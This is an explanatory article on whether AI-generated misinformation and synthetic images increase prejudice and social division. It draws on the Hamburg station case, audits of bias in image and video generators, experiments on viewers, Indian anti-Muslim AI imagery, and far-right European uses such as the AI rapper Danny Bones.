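# AI-Generated Misinformation and Synthetic Content as a Cause of Prejudice and Social Division

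## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

AI-generated misinformation is false or misleading content that people make with generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound and video on request. It is one part of a larger body of AI-generated content, much of it harmless and some of it openly hostile to immigrants, women, or ethnic and religious minorities. Researchers, campaigners and parliamentarians have argued that this material makes people more prejudiced and sets groups against one another. Most elements of this causal claim were present in events in Hamburg in the spring of 2025.

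On the evening of Friday 23 May, a 39-year-old woman stabbed 15 people at Hamburg's main railway station. Two bystanders and the police stopped her. A court later ruled that the woman, who has schizophrenia, was not criminally responsible, and confined her permanently (Blackburn, *Woman who stabbed 15 at Hamburg train station confined to psychiatric hospital*, 2026). One bystander was Mohammed al-Mohammed, a Syrian teenager who had come to Germany in 2022 and had been refused asylum. By his own account, in New Lines Magazine's *How AI Became the Far Right's Newest Weapon Against Refugees*, he pushed the woman away, another man tackled her, and al-Mohammed pinned her down until officers came.

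After the Hamburg knife attack, the German press ran a picture of a passer-by named al-Mohammed, and within days people were making jokes about him. Fact-checkers at the broadcaster Deutsche Welle traced the images in DW's *Hamburg knife attack* (2025). Some users had pasted him in front of the Eiffel Tower, or into Washington or Moscow, with captions saying the Ukraine peace talks could now begin. A far more convincing image, made with AI, showed a young man very like al-Mohammed at a busy German station, but with a slightly wider face and a garbled logo on his jacket. Users took it for a press photograph, noticed that he looked different from one day to the next, and concluded that journalists were faking him. One X post mocking reporters for this had more than 600,000 views when DW checked, although no established outlet had used the picture. A right-wing tabloid asked why police statements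 never mentioned al-Mohammed. The police answered that they do not name witnesses on principle, and confirmed that to their knowledge one of the passers-by had that name.

Al-Mohammed told New Lines Magazine that the reaction had "devastated" him, and no experiment is needed to establish that harm. DW also wrote that many users became readier to doubt the whole story. This is plausible, but a view count and a few replies do not show how many did, or what those users had thought of Syrians a week earlier.

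### The terms

**Synthetic content** is text, images, audio or video that someone has made or substantially altered with generative AI. The European Commission (2026) uses a similar definition in its guidelines on the European Union's AI Act, which includes mixtures of human and machine work but excludes standard editing. It is not always clear whether an image qualifies. New Lines Magazine attributes the pictures of al-Mohammed against false backgrounds to generative AI, while DW calls them photo montages, which can be made without AI. **AI slop** is synthetic content produced cheaply and in bulk, mainly to attract attention, with little care for truth or quality.

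A **deepfake** is synthetic audio, image or video that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. EU law uses the word more broadly. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how social media platforms label such material, sets out the European Commission's reading. The content must resemble people, objects, places or events that exist or plausibly could, and it must falsely appear authentic or truthful. A photorealistic crowd of invented migrants on an invented beach is therefore a deepfake in EU law, but only synthetic content in the narrower sense, because it shows no real person.

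**Misinformation** is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive, and **disinformation** is the deliberate kind. Some researchers, including Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, use "misinformation" more narrowly, for falsehoods that their makers and spreaders do not know to be false. The wider sense is more useful for AI-generated pictures, because the person who makes one may know it is fake while the thousands who forward it do not.

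Public debate tends to confuse three things that such content might cause. A **stereotype** is a belief that members of a group share certain traits, for instance that Syrians are violent. **Prejudice** is a negative attitude towards people because of the group they belong to. **Discrimination** is treating people worse because of their group. A landlord who dislikes Syrians may still let a flat to one because the law requires it or the rent is good. Another landlord, who has nothing against Syrians, may turn one away for fear of complaints from other tenants. So if people in an experiment express colder attitudes after watching a video, that does not show discrimination, and a rise in refused tenancies does not by itself prove a rise in prejudice.

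**Social division** is hostility and mistrust between groups, including **affective polarisation**, which is people's dislike of their political opponents. False claims can increase division even when nobody believes them. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Republican who correctly recognises a Democrat's claim as nonsense and thinks less of Democrats because of it.

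**Exposure** means that a person saw a piece of content, which platforms' view counts only approximate. **Engagement** means likes, shares and comments, but some reports add views, which can make the total many times larger and makes totals hard to compare. A **recommender system** is the software that decides which posts a platform shows each user. **Community Notes** is X's system for users to write and rate corrections attached to misleading posts. Experimenters often report an **effect size**, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Suppose people rate their warmth towards immigrants from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If those who watched a hostile video average 2 points lower than those who did not, *d* is 2/20, or 0.1, which is small. A 10-point gap would give 0.5, which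 is moderate.

### The causal chain and its two routes

For a synthetic image to end in harm to a group, a series of things has to happen:

1. Making: someone produces the image.
2. Spreading: people share it, and recommender systems place it in feeds.
3. Seeing: a person looks at it, for long enough to take it in.
4. Believing: that person accepts what it conveys.
5. Attitude change: the person thinks worse of the group than before.
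6. Behaviour: the person votes differently, sends abuse, refuses a tenant, or joins a mob.

People drop out at every link in the causal chain, so a very large number at the start can leave almost none at the end. A small average effect can also accompany serious harm. A riot like those that followed the Southport stabbings in England in 2024 needs only some hundreds of people, who would barely change an average taken over millions of users.

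Evidence is scarcer for the later steps in the causal chain, partly for practical reasons. Posts are easy to collect, but as Tay and colleagues note, ethical concerns limit researchers' ability to expose people to harmful falsehoods, and much of the data on what people saw is held by platforms or contained in encrypted chats.

"Believing" an image can mean two different things. In deception, the viewer takes the image for a record of something that happened. In illustration, the viewer knows the image is made up and accepts the idea behind it. The Hamburg montages worked by illustration, since nobody thought al-Mohammed had flown to Paris. The station lookalike worked by deception, but unusually, the users who mistook it for press work came to disbelieve something true.

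The clearest examples of illustration come from India. Scroll.in describes an AI picture of a man in a skullcap wielding a knife beneath a sign for "Abdul beef shop" while cows weep outside. The picture depicts an old accusation against Muslims in a country where many Hindus consider cows sacred. It would be just as effective if every viewer knew it was AI-generated.

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. They sorted the portrayals of politicians they heard about by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden, and by whether the portrayal flattered or attacked. Deception was not the main motive. Indian creators often made the AI obvious deliberately to avoid defamation suits and protect their reputations.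 One consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, had an image of a candidate made "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was artificial. He said that people who grasped the message "do not care whether the image is real".

Shrivastav was describing his own trade, and he described it flatteringly. His account is good evidence of what creators intend, but weak evidence that such images persuade people, and even weaker evidence that an obviously artificial picture can turn people against a minority. It does bear on regulation, because the EU's definition of a deepfake depends on the content falsely appearing authentic. A cartoonish image that deceives nobody will mostly fall outside that definition, however vicious its message.

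Many images fall between the two routes. Natalia Stanusch, a researcher at the European non-profit AI Forensics, told New Lines Magazine that her team had mostly not found "completely made-up stories" in the far-right images it studied. It found exaggerated versions of the usual news pictures of migration, such as the AI-generated boats full of migrants in a campaign by France's National Rally. Because such boats exist, a viewer who mistakes one of these images for a photograph has been deceived about how the picture was made, but perhaps about little else.

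### What would have circulated anyway

Tay and colleagues treat causation as a comparison between a world that contains the suspected cause and a world equal in all respects except that the cause is absent. With AI content it is easy to get the second world wrong, because taking away the AI does not take away the hostility. After one run of stabbings, DW found users posting genuine footage of Muslims at religious gatherings, with captions about "Europe's growing Muslim migrant problem". No AI was necessary. The comparison has to be this one:

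> AI's contribution = outcome with the AI content − outcome with the hostile content that would have circulated anyway

The outcome can be anything measurable, such as average warmth towards Syrians or the number of assaults in a month. Replacing the second term in the subtraction with a world free of hostile content changes the question to whether hostile content does harm. A person can consistently believe that hostile content does a great deal of harm and that AI has so far added little to that harm.

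The Hamburg material divides fairly well along these lines. The tabloid's question about the police statements needed no picture. Anyone with Photoshop could have made the Eiffel Tower montage. The lookalike at the station is the hardest to imagine without AI. A skilled forger could have made it, but probably would not have gone to the trouble for a joke about a teenager.

The number of views an AI-generated image gets can greatly overstate how many people it exposes to hostility they would not otherwise have seen. In an invented example, an AI image of menacing migrants gets 1,000,000 views on a platform. Of these, 200,000 are repeat views, so 800,000 people saw it. Most of them follow accounts that post against immigration every day, and the recommender system would have shown 700,000 of them another hostile post in the same slot, perhaps a cropped photograph or an angry caption. The other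 100,000 would have seen football or a recipe. The image therefore exposed 100,000 people to hostility they would otherwise have missed in that slot, a tenth of the view count.

The number of additional exposures depends on the audience. If the image had come from a page that usually posts kittens, nearly all 800,000 might have been additional. The count also doesn't measure how strong each exposure was. For the 700,000, the effect of the AI image depends on whether it was more or less persuasive than the post it replaced. If real footage moves people more than a synthetic scene does, AI's contribution among them could even be negative.

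### The main positions

Most campaign groups argue that AI increases hate. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025), an American think tank, collected AI images that dehumanise, sexualise or criminalise Muslims in India, or incite violence against them. It argues that tools such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion are fuelling hatred there. MediaNama, an Indian technology news site, summarises the argument by saying that the technology makes old prejudices "scalable, faster, cheaper, and harder to trace". Tell MAMA, which records anti-Muslim hatred in Britain, makes a similar argument about hatred of Muslims and migrants. CyberWell (2026), which monitors antisemitism online, confirmed 307 antisemitic AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026.

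These collections show that the material exists. But the collectors looked for posts that were both AI-made and hateful, so the collections do not show what share of all hateful posts are AI-made, or what the same accounts would have posted without AI. Better evidence for the multiplier comes from people who describe using it. An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that ChatGPT varied the captions in a paid campaign enough to keep fact-checkers from spotting it, and Shrivastav could now work in parts of India whose languages he did not speak.

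Another view is that AI-generated images are old propaganda in a new form. Ahmed al-Kurdi, a Syrian comedian in Germany who worked on a film about how the media portrayed Syrians, recalled for New Lines Magazine that ordinary news photographs had shown refugees massed behind gates, in front of a row of police, or from above. Stanusch's exaggerated news pictures fit the same account. Tay and colleagues argue that even if such images are a symptom of prejudice, removing them could still make a difference, because a symptom can have effects of its own. Distrust may make people receptive to falsehoods, which then deepen the distrust. They compare this to a fire, which needs both oxygen and a match.

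Sceptics doubt that AI-generated falsehoods are more than a minor part of what people see. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Falsehoods were plentiful and free before generative AI, people who wanted them could find them, and attention is finite. The average internet user also sees very little misinformation. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted outsized effects had not occurred.

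The supply of AI-generated content has grown a great deal since 2023. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that nearly 25% of a large sample of web pages contained AI-generated text by August 2026, against almost none before 2022. Growth was fastest among the pages least central in the web's link network, which is roughly what a sceptic would predict. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that claims with confirmed or suspected AI involvement made up 24% of all checks at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, between January 2025 and March 2026, three times the share of a year earlier. That rise doesn't show whether AI tools added new falsehoods or merely replaced older ways of making them, because AI's share would have risen in both cases.

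The argument from demand is strongest where people go looking for content. A recommender system can show a hostile image to someone who never asked for one, although its recommendations also depend on what people linger on, so demand still plays a part. The argument is also about falsehoods and, in the 2025 paper, elections, but someone may come to like their neighbours less without changing their vote.

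Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues are among the researchers who expect certain falsehoods to matter in particular circumstances and most to matter little. They assessed 112 AI-related items that Full Fact had checked, and judged that 46 had substantive potential for harm and 66 had little or none. In 24 of the 66, too few people believed the claim for it to have the feared effect. These are judgements of potential harm. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are spreading widely or could hurt someone, which makes it more striking that most of the items were judged to have little or no potential for harm.

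All of that evidence is British. Simon, Altay and Mercier concede that their evidence also comes mostly from wealthy democracies with strong news media, and that the effect could be larger elsewhere. The weeping cows example comes from outside those democracies.

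## Stereotypes that image and video generators add unasked

The maker of the Indian picture of the man with the knife and the weeping cows wanted an ugly picture of a Muslim, but a generator can also add a stereotype to a picture that nobody meant to be about any group. For example, someone illustrating a recruitment leaflet might type "a photo of a pilot". The prompt doesn't specify sex, skin colour, age or background, but a photograph has to show them, so the software must supply them.

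### How a generator fills the gaps

Most image generators learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures that developers collect from the web. Researchers have studied the effects most closely in Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download. During training, engineers add random noise to a picture, and the model has to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Features that often appear in pictures captioned with a given word help it make this prediction. If most pictures captioned "pilot" show a white man in a dark uniform, the model learns to associate the word with all of those features, even if no caption mentions them.

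The software makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, guided by the prompt. An early step may leave a blur that looks slightly more like a man's face than a woman's, and later steps add details that fit a man's face.

Stable Diffusion also uses a technique called guidance, which makes pictures match their prompts more closely. At each step the software makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and magnifies the difference:

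> prediction used = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

At a guidance scale (w) of 1, guidance has no effect, but users commonly set w to about 7.5, which makes the pictures fit the prompt better and vary less. If men make up half of all the people in the training pictures and 70% of the pilots, the odds that a pilot is a man are 7 to 3. Guidance in effect raises those odds to the power w. At w = 2 they become 49 to 9, so 84% of the generated pilots are men, and at 7.5 the share passes 99%. Real models follow this arithmetic only roughly, but it shows how a majority in the training data can become nearly universal in the output.

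Developers also filter the training pictures, tune the model towards results that users like, and sometimes rewrite prompts. Each of these steps can shift the mix of people. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) tried to separate the model's effect from that of its data. They generated 10,000 images from "a photo of a person" with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a 2023 version, and compared them with 88,714 faces from the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Men and women were equally common in the training faces, but 65% of the generated people were men. White people made up 63% of the training faces but only 47% of the generated ones. The comparison is loose, because pictures of women are probably captioned "woman" more often than "person". Still, the model did not simply copy its data, and it did not exaggerate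 every imbalance.

The additions go beyond faces. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* compared pictures from prompts that differed only in the word for the person's sex and found that objects elsewhere in the scene, such as the musical instrument, also changed.

### What the audits found

For *OpenAI's Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025), WIRED gave OpenAI's video generator 25 short prompts, ten times each. The pilots, chief executives and college professors were all men, and the flight attendants, receptionists and nurses were all women. Half the women in the job videos smiled, but none of the men did. The prompt "A disabled person" produced ten people in wheelchairs, none of them moving. Skin colour varied more, and half of the men generated for "a political leader" had darker skin.

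Ten videos per prompt is a small sample, so ten male pilots are weaker evidence of stereotyping than they seem. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compares its results with 2023 labour statistics, in which women make up 9% of American pilots. A generator that matched the workforce would produce ten men in a row about 39% of the time. Ten male chief executives are stronger evidence, because women hold 31% of those posts and a generator that matched that share would produce ten men in a row only about 2% of the time.

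Gupta and Brown's own audit is much larger. They prompted four successive versions of Stable Diffusion with 20 job titles, each phrased in five neutral ways, and generated 8,000 images. Men appeared in 76.4% of all the images, and in 57.6% of those for ten jobs held mostly by women. Women make up 82% of American social workers, but only 22% of the social workers in Stable Diffusion 2.1's images. They make up 48% of scientists in the statistics, and between 1% and 18% in the images.

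Newer versions did not improve steadily. On average, women's share of the images fell short of their share of the workforce by 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 31 in SDXL and 20 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest of the four. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed a slight majority of women among teachers and social workers, as in the actual workforce. But 98% of its pilots were men, up from between 80% and 88% in the earlier versions, which had overrepresented women among pilots.

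Gupta and Brown used software called DeepFace to classify people as men or women, in a mode that returns a label even when it finds no face. One of them checked only 50 images by hand and agreed with 48 of the labels. Errors on that scale could shift the figures for individual jobs by several points, but could not produce a 60-point gap for social workers.

Findings on commercial generators are harder to summarise. In a small side test on five jobs, Gupta and Brown found that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 depicted men 68.5% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers* found that OpenAI's older DALL-E roughly matched the real shares of women and of white people among doctors.

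Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used prompts that named no job. He gave Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four near-synonyms, such as "a person" and "someone", and generated 400 images from each prompt on each model. Software classed over 96% of the 3,200 people as white, and nearly all were young adults. Women made up 94% of Gemini's people, while men made up 71% of OpenAI's. Wording strongly affected OpenAI's model, which produced 99% men for "a human being" and 72.5% women for "someone". Both models depict the same world and were probably trained on much of the same web data, so the large difference in their sex ratios must come partly from how each company selects data and tunes its product. The racial labels are rough, since the software classed almost all of Gemini's faces as white even though they covered a wider range of skin tones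 than OpenAI's.

Prompts about crime and migration produce results closer to the hostile stereotypes usually associated with prejudice. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked SDXL for images of criminals and of poor people, most of the people shown were Black. For "terrorist", the model showed Middle Eastern people most often, and none of the 10,000 images showed a white person. The model also made Middle Eastern people look more alike than any other group. In a small sample, all the Middle Eastern men had brown skin and beards.

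*GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) used the same model with 40 prompts, including "an immigrant", "a refugee" and "a deportee". The researchers merged many portraits for each prompt into one composite face by taking the median of every pixel. The composites for marginalised and criminal roles had darker skin than the rest, and those for white-collar roles had lighter skin. Ding and colleagues sorted the prompts into five social groups, and these groups accounted for 59% of the variation in skin tone. That figure is rough, because the grouping was their own and each prompt had only one composite. Some of the pattern may reflect real demography, since many refugees come from countries where most people have darker skin, but this explanation is weaker for "a felon".

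### Corrections that misfire

The simplest correction is to ask the generator for diversity. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, using videos of people in 17 occupations and of winners of seven awards. They used CLIP, a program that represents similar pictures with similar lists of numbers, to measure whether the videos for "janitor", for example, were closer to videos of Black or of white people. Without any correction, the results followed the real workforce closely. The correlation between a job's score for maleness and its actual share of men was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

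They then added an instruction against bias to each prompt. The results for every job shifted towards women and Black people, whatever the starting point. This made the generated scientists more mixed, but it also strengthened the model's existing association of janitors and postal workers with Black people.

Sun and colleagues also report that videos of white people were closer to pleasant scenes than videos of Black people were, with a *d* of 1.13. That figure deserves more caution because effect sizes here compare sets of videos rather than people's attitudes. CLIP was also trained on web pictures, so some of the association may come from CLIP. Human raters confirmed the direction of the job and award results.

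Corrections can also override what the user asked for. In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it had produced images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. OpenAI warns in its published notes on Sora, quoted by WIRED, that "overcorrections can be equally harmful". WIRED also found a simpler failure in its own tests, where four of the ten videos for "a white person running" showed a Black runner in white clothes.

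AlDahoul and colleagues used a more exact method. They made 12 variants of SDXL, one for each combination of six races and two sexes, and had the software choose among them at random. Sex and race then came out nearly equal for every job and trait, including "terrorist". The user sets the target shares, and so has to decide whether they should be equal or match the national workforce or the staff of the company that commissioned the images. Users can also word their prompts carefully, but this helps only partly. Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025), in *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, found that German job titles naming both sexes reduced the surplus of men in pictures of scientific and technical jobs without removing it.

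### Do the pictures change how people judge others?

Audits measure what image generators produce, but a person usually chooses one picture from several before an audience sees it. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, studied this choice in five experiments with 2,994 American adults. People were more likely to pick a stereotyped option when they were shown more of them. Telling them about AI stereotypes led them to avoid those they considered harmful, but not those they considered harmless. They would probably consider a picture of a smiling female receptionist harmless.

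Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested the effect on viewers. When they asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, 85% of the results were white men, although only 44% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race. In each of 100 rounds, 100 participants saw photographs of six real people (a man and a woman each of white, Asian and Black appearance) and clicked on the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at AI images of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, about as long as people look at a picture on a phone, and repeated the task.

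Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the AI images, about twice the rate expected by chance, and 38.2% of the time afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two groups' changes was close to moderate (*d* = 0.46), and a follow-up with a slightly different task produced the same result.

The experiment measured a stereotype about who does a job, so it gives little evidence about whether anybody came to like Black women less. The participants who saw the AI images also knew they were looking at financial managers and then had to say who looked like one, so some may have guessed the purpose. The control group had no such cue. Ordinary stock photographs of managers would have been a stricter control and would have shown more clearly what the AI added.

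Such a control is needed because conventional media have similar effects. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) examined pictures from popular culture and found far fewer people from racial minorities than white people. It also reported evidence from survey experiments that uniform casts may reinforce bias while mixed ones can reduce it. An advertiser who switches from stock photographs to SDXL may be replacing one skewed source of images with another.

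AlDahoul and colleagues provide the closest independent check on Glickman and Sharot. They showed Americans six AI faces and then asked them to estimate, for example, the percentage of American accountants who are men or of Middle Eastern men who have beards. Compared with seeing no faces, seeing six men raised estimates of men's share of the job, seeing six bearded men raised estimates for beards, and seeing six women in headcovers raised estimates for headcovers. Six white faces did not significantly raise estimates of how white a profession was. Mixed sets lowered the estimates in all four cases. The results were the same whether the images were labeled as AI-generated or as an artist's work, so the effect did not depend on deception.

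These are again beliefs about proportions, and a lower estimate is not always more accurate. The Middle Eastern faces are the closest these experiments came to studying migration. Believing that most Middle Eastern men have beards may make them seem more alike and more foreign, but the participants did not say whether they would want a Middle Eastern man as a neighbour. No participant in these studies saw SDXL's images of refugees or deportees and then answered questions about real refugees or deportees.

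*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, October 2026) looked beyond beliefs to something like a hiring decision. The team first audited 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. Each received the same prompt, which asked for a person of a given race or nationality, sex and occupation, facing the camera, and did not mention looks. The team compared 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs of real people, using three programs that score attractiveness, and had 550 American adults rate a sample. On a scale from 1 to 7, the adults rated the photographs 3.10 on average, and they rated faces from each of the 23 generators with enough images 0.34 to 2.06 points higher.

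The gain was unequal. All three programs put faces from the prompts "Black", "Ethiopian" and "Nigerian" in the bottom three. Because such programs may themselves favour white faces, Alvero and colleagues also ran them on the real photographs. On their main measure, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated images. The ordering by race still depends on software whose scores agree only moderately with human ratings, and the main program narrowly missed the agreement standard the team had set in advance.

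In the experiment, 570 American adults rated applicants for a job as a customer success associate. Everyone first rated the same four candidates, which showed how strict each person was. They then saw twelve profiles with photographs of real people, the same for everyone, mixed with eight whose faces depended on the group. One group saw real faces on those eight, another saw the same faces smoothed and brightened, and a third saw AI-generated faces. The written qualifications in each slot were the same for every group, and there were no names. Any difference between groups in the ratings of the twelve shared profiles therefore had to come from the eight that varied.

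| Ratings of the twelve identical real candidates | After real faces | After retouched faces | After AI faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability (1 to 7) | 5.26 | 5.26 | 0.15 lower than after real faces |
| Advanced to interview | 77.4% | 78.2% | 72.5% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 5.23 | 0.17 lower than after real faces |

Retouching had no measurable effect. After participants saw AI faces, about five fewer real candidates in every hundred reached an interview, which converts to a *d* of about 0.15. The AI-faced candidates themselves scored slightly higher than real-faced ones on hireability and trustworthiness, so participants did not simply dislike artificial faces.

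The evidence is strongest for trustworthiness. If exposure had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, compared with about 4% for the other two outcomes, which is close to the usual 5% cut-off. The statistical model planned for the interview decisions also failed to give a stable estimate, so Alvero and colleagues used a different one.

The researchers also chose the eight AI faces for their looks. Earlier raters had given those faces an average attractiveness score of 5.75, above the mean for even the highest-rated generator (5.16), while the real faces scored 2.99. Ordinary AI faces should have a weaker effect. Retouched faces were a milder treatment, and no group saw photographs of equally attractive real people, such as fashion models. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the effect came from the faces being artificial or from their being beautiful.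 Older experiments without AI found that looking at very attractive people lowers ratings of ordinary ones.

The drop is an average over all twelve candidates, so it shows a penalty on real people in general. It is not evidence of discrimination, which would require Black applicants or women to have lost more than others. The comparison could hurt some groups more if generators beautify white faces more than Black ones, but testing that would require an experiment on the effect of the candidates' race.

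None of these studies establishes whether the effects last. Glickman and Sharot leave that question to further research, and Alvero and colleagues ran a single session. A person who scrolls past such pictures every day might absorb much more than these participants did, or might stop noticing the pictures. The only hint about whether more exposure has a larger effect comes from Alvero and colleagues, who found no sign that the penalty grew with each additional AI face, from the first to the eighth.

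## Who makes hostile synthetic content and what they gain

Someone who types "a photo of a pilot" can get a stereotype without wanting one, but other people make hostile pictures deliberately or without caring what they show. Political movements and parties want supporters. Commercial creators want the money that views bring. Influence operations, which are covert campaigns to shift opinion, often in another country, serve the state or client behind them. These motives overlap, but it helps to distinguish them. For example, a rule that stopped payments for hostile posts could put a commercial creator out of business but would hardly affect a party.

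### Political movements and parties

For *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India*, researchers at the Center for the Study of Organized Hate examined 297 public accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram. They used purposive sampling, deliberately choosing extremist right-wing accounts with many followers, high engagement and a steady record of hateful posts. On these accounts they found 1,326 AI-generated images and videos from May 2023 to May 2025 that contained explicit hateful references to Muslims.

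That is between four and five posts per account in two years, which is few for accounts with such a record. Unless the researchers missed many such posts, AI images were a small part of what these people published.

Most of the posts fell under four themes. Some illustrated conspiracy theories, such as "Love Jihad" (the claim that Muslim men seduce Hindu women to convert them) and "Rail Jihad" (the claim that Muslims sabotage trains). Some dehumanised Muslims, for instance as snakes in skullcaps. Others sexualised Muslim women, and the rest made violence look attractive or funny, sometimes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. What a movement gains from an image generator is clearest with the conspiracy theories. It can now generate pictures of a plot that doesn't exist, where people used to have to draw it, stage it or borrow an unrelated photograph.

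The researchers put total engagement at 27.3 million, but that figure consists mostly of views on X:

| Platform | Posts | Views | Likes, comments and shares | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 509 | 24.1 million | 0.77 million | 24.9 million |
| Instagram | 462 | about 0.4 million | 1.87 million | 2.32 million |
| Facebook | 355 | none listed | 0.14 million | 0.15 million |
| All | 1,326 | 24.5 million | 2.8 million | 27.3 million |

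The Instagram view count is inferred. The researchers describe Instagram engagement as likes, comments and shares, but the published total is about 450,000 higher than their sum, and the overall view count is 400,000 higher than X's alone. Without views, the total falls to about 2.8 million, and Instagram, rather than X, accounts for two thirds of it.

The same problem affects the report's best-known finding, that sexualised images of Muslim women drew the most engagement, with 6.7 million interactions. Al Jazeera's *Looked so real* repeated the figure. It is more than twice the number of likes, comments and shares in the whole collection, so it must include views. The 6.4 million for dehumanising images and the 6 million for conspiracy theories, which appear in The Mooknayak's *Synthetic Hate*, must also include views. The average X post had about 47,000 views, so the difference between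 sexualised and dehumanising images equals the views of only six or seven average posts. The totals do not show that people responded more to the sexualised images than to the others.

The researchers found very few AI posts before June 2024 and a sharp rise afterwards. They think OpenAI probably sped up adoption when it built its image generator into ChatGPT in September 2023, which is possible, though the rise came nine months later. The peaks match events more closely. One came in September 2024, with the "Rail Jihad" theory, and another in March 2025, during the craze for Ghibli-style pictures. If the researchers chose accounts that were popular towards the end of the period, part of the rise may also come from the sampling, since some of those accounts may have been small or inactive in 2023.

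Hindu nationalist media outlets, notably OpIndia, Sudarshan News and Panchjanya, both made and republished AI-generated anti-Muslim images. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Images Fuel Surge Of Anti-Muslim Hate In India, Finds Report* also names Swarajya and Organiser Weekly. MediaNama describes a "closed-loop system" in which the outlets make the images look legitimate and their audience then spreads them. The outlets can illustrate any accusation for free, and their readers get images that look like published news. The risk of removal was also small, since only one of 187 reported posts was removed.

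In Europe, political parties have published such images themselves. The National Rally's pictures of migrant boats were part of a 2024 campaign called "Europe without them". According to New Lines Magazine, another picture in the campaign showed what seemed to be a Muslim scholar in a mosque, with a caption accusing Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen of compromising themselves with Islamists. In April 2025, Italian opposition parties filed a complaint against the League, Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini's party, over AI images of men of colour attacking women or police officers. An investigation by the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, found similar material from far-right parties and influencers in several countries, including Alternative for Germany (AfD), France's Reconquest and Sovereign Poland, according to the Center for the Study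 of Organized Hate. A typical example contrasted an idyllic white community with threatening dark-skinned migrants.

AI-generated pictures of migrants have practical advantages for a party. No photographer owns them, nobody in them can complain, and the scenes need never have happened. But these cases do not show what share of a party's output is synthetic, or whether the pictures won votes that ordinary posters would not have won. Politicians can also express hostility without synthetic images. The AfD's Marie-Thérèse Kaiser did so in words under a photograph of Mohammed al-Mohammed, offering a ticket to send him back to his country.

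### Danny Bones

Danny Bones is an AI-generated British rapper created by a group called the Node Project. His videos show him with "MASS DEPORTATION UNIT" on his back or at the head of a crowd carrying St George's crosses. In *Meet the AI rapper funded by a far-right party* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, found that Advance UK had paid the group for its main video in the Gorton and Denton by-election of February 2026. The party, which stood to the right of Nigel Farage's Reform UK, and the Node Project both confirmed the payment. The two-minute video was a patriotic montage of British history that used the instrumental from one Danny Bones track and a phrase from another. It had nearly a quarter of a million views by March.

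The reporters made tracks in a similar style within minutes, using common AI music tools. Heron Lopes, a political scientist at Leiden University, told them that such music used to take months and that now "Kids could produce it". But the makers were professionals. Five months later, *Revealed* (Williamson, Childs and Webb, 2026) named them as Denver Bamber, a music producer whose songs had 120 million streams in 2025, and Theo Blackledge, a 3D animator. Bamber, who has worked mostly with Black British rappers, also sells artists a £500 package that includes advice on branding. Anyone can now make a passable nationalist rap track, but turning one into a character with a following may still take professional skill.

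The sums involved were modest. The candidate's expense return lists £4,000 paid to Bamber's company for videos. Bamber told Williamson and colleagues that this work was unconnected with the Node Project, which is hard to reconcile with the group's confirmation in March. By 9 August the Node Project had also raised just over £2,000 from 143 supporters on a donation site, and it was selling T-shirts at £35. Danny Bones had more than half a million plays on Spotify, where he was eligible for payment, but the group earned nothing from TikTok or from YouTube's advertising. In early August, Instagram and TikTok banned the accounts.

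Publicity may have helped sales. Matteo Bergamini runs Shout Out UK, the media literacy organisation that worked with the Bureau on its investigation. In *The Monetisation of Outrage*, he writes that the Node Project presented itself as the victim of a media smear and urged supporters to buy memberships at £20 to £100. Four Bones-themed meme coins (cryptocurrencies that trade on a joke or a trend) also appeared, and some traders cited the news coverage as a reason to buy. Bergamini has an interest in the matter because he is campaigning for a levy on technology companies to fund media literacy teaching.

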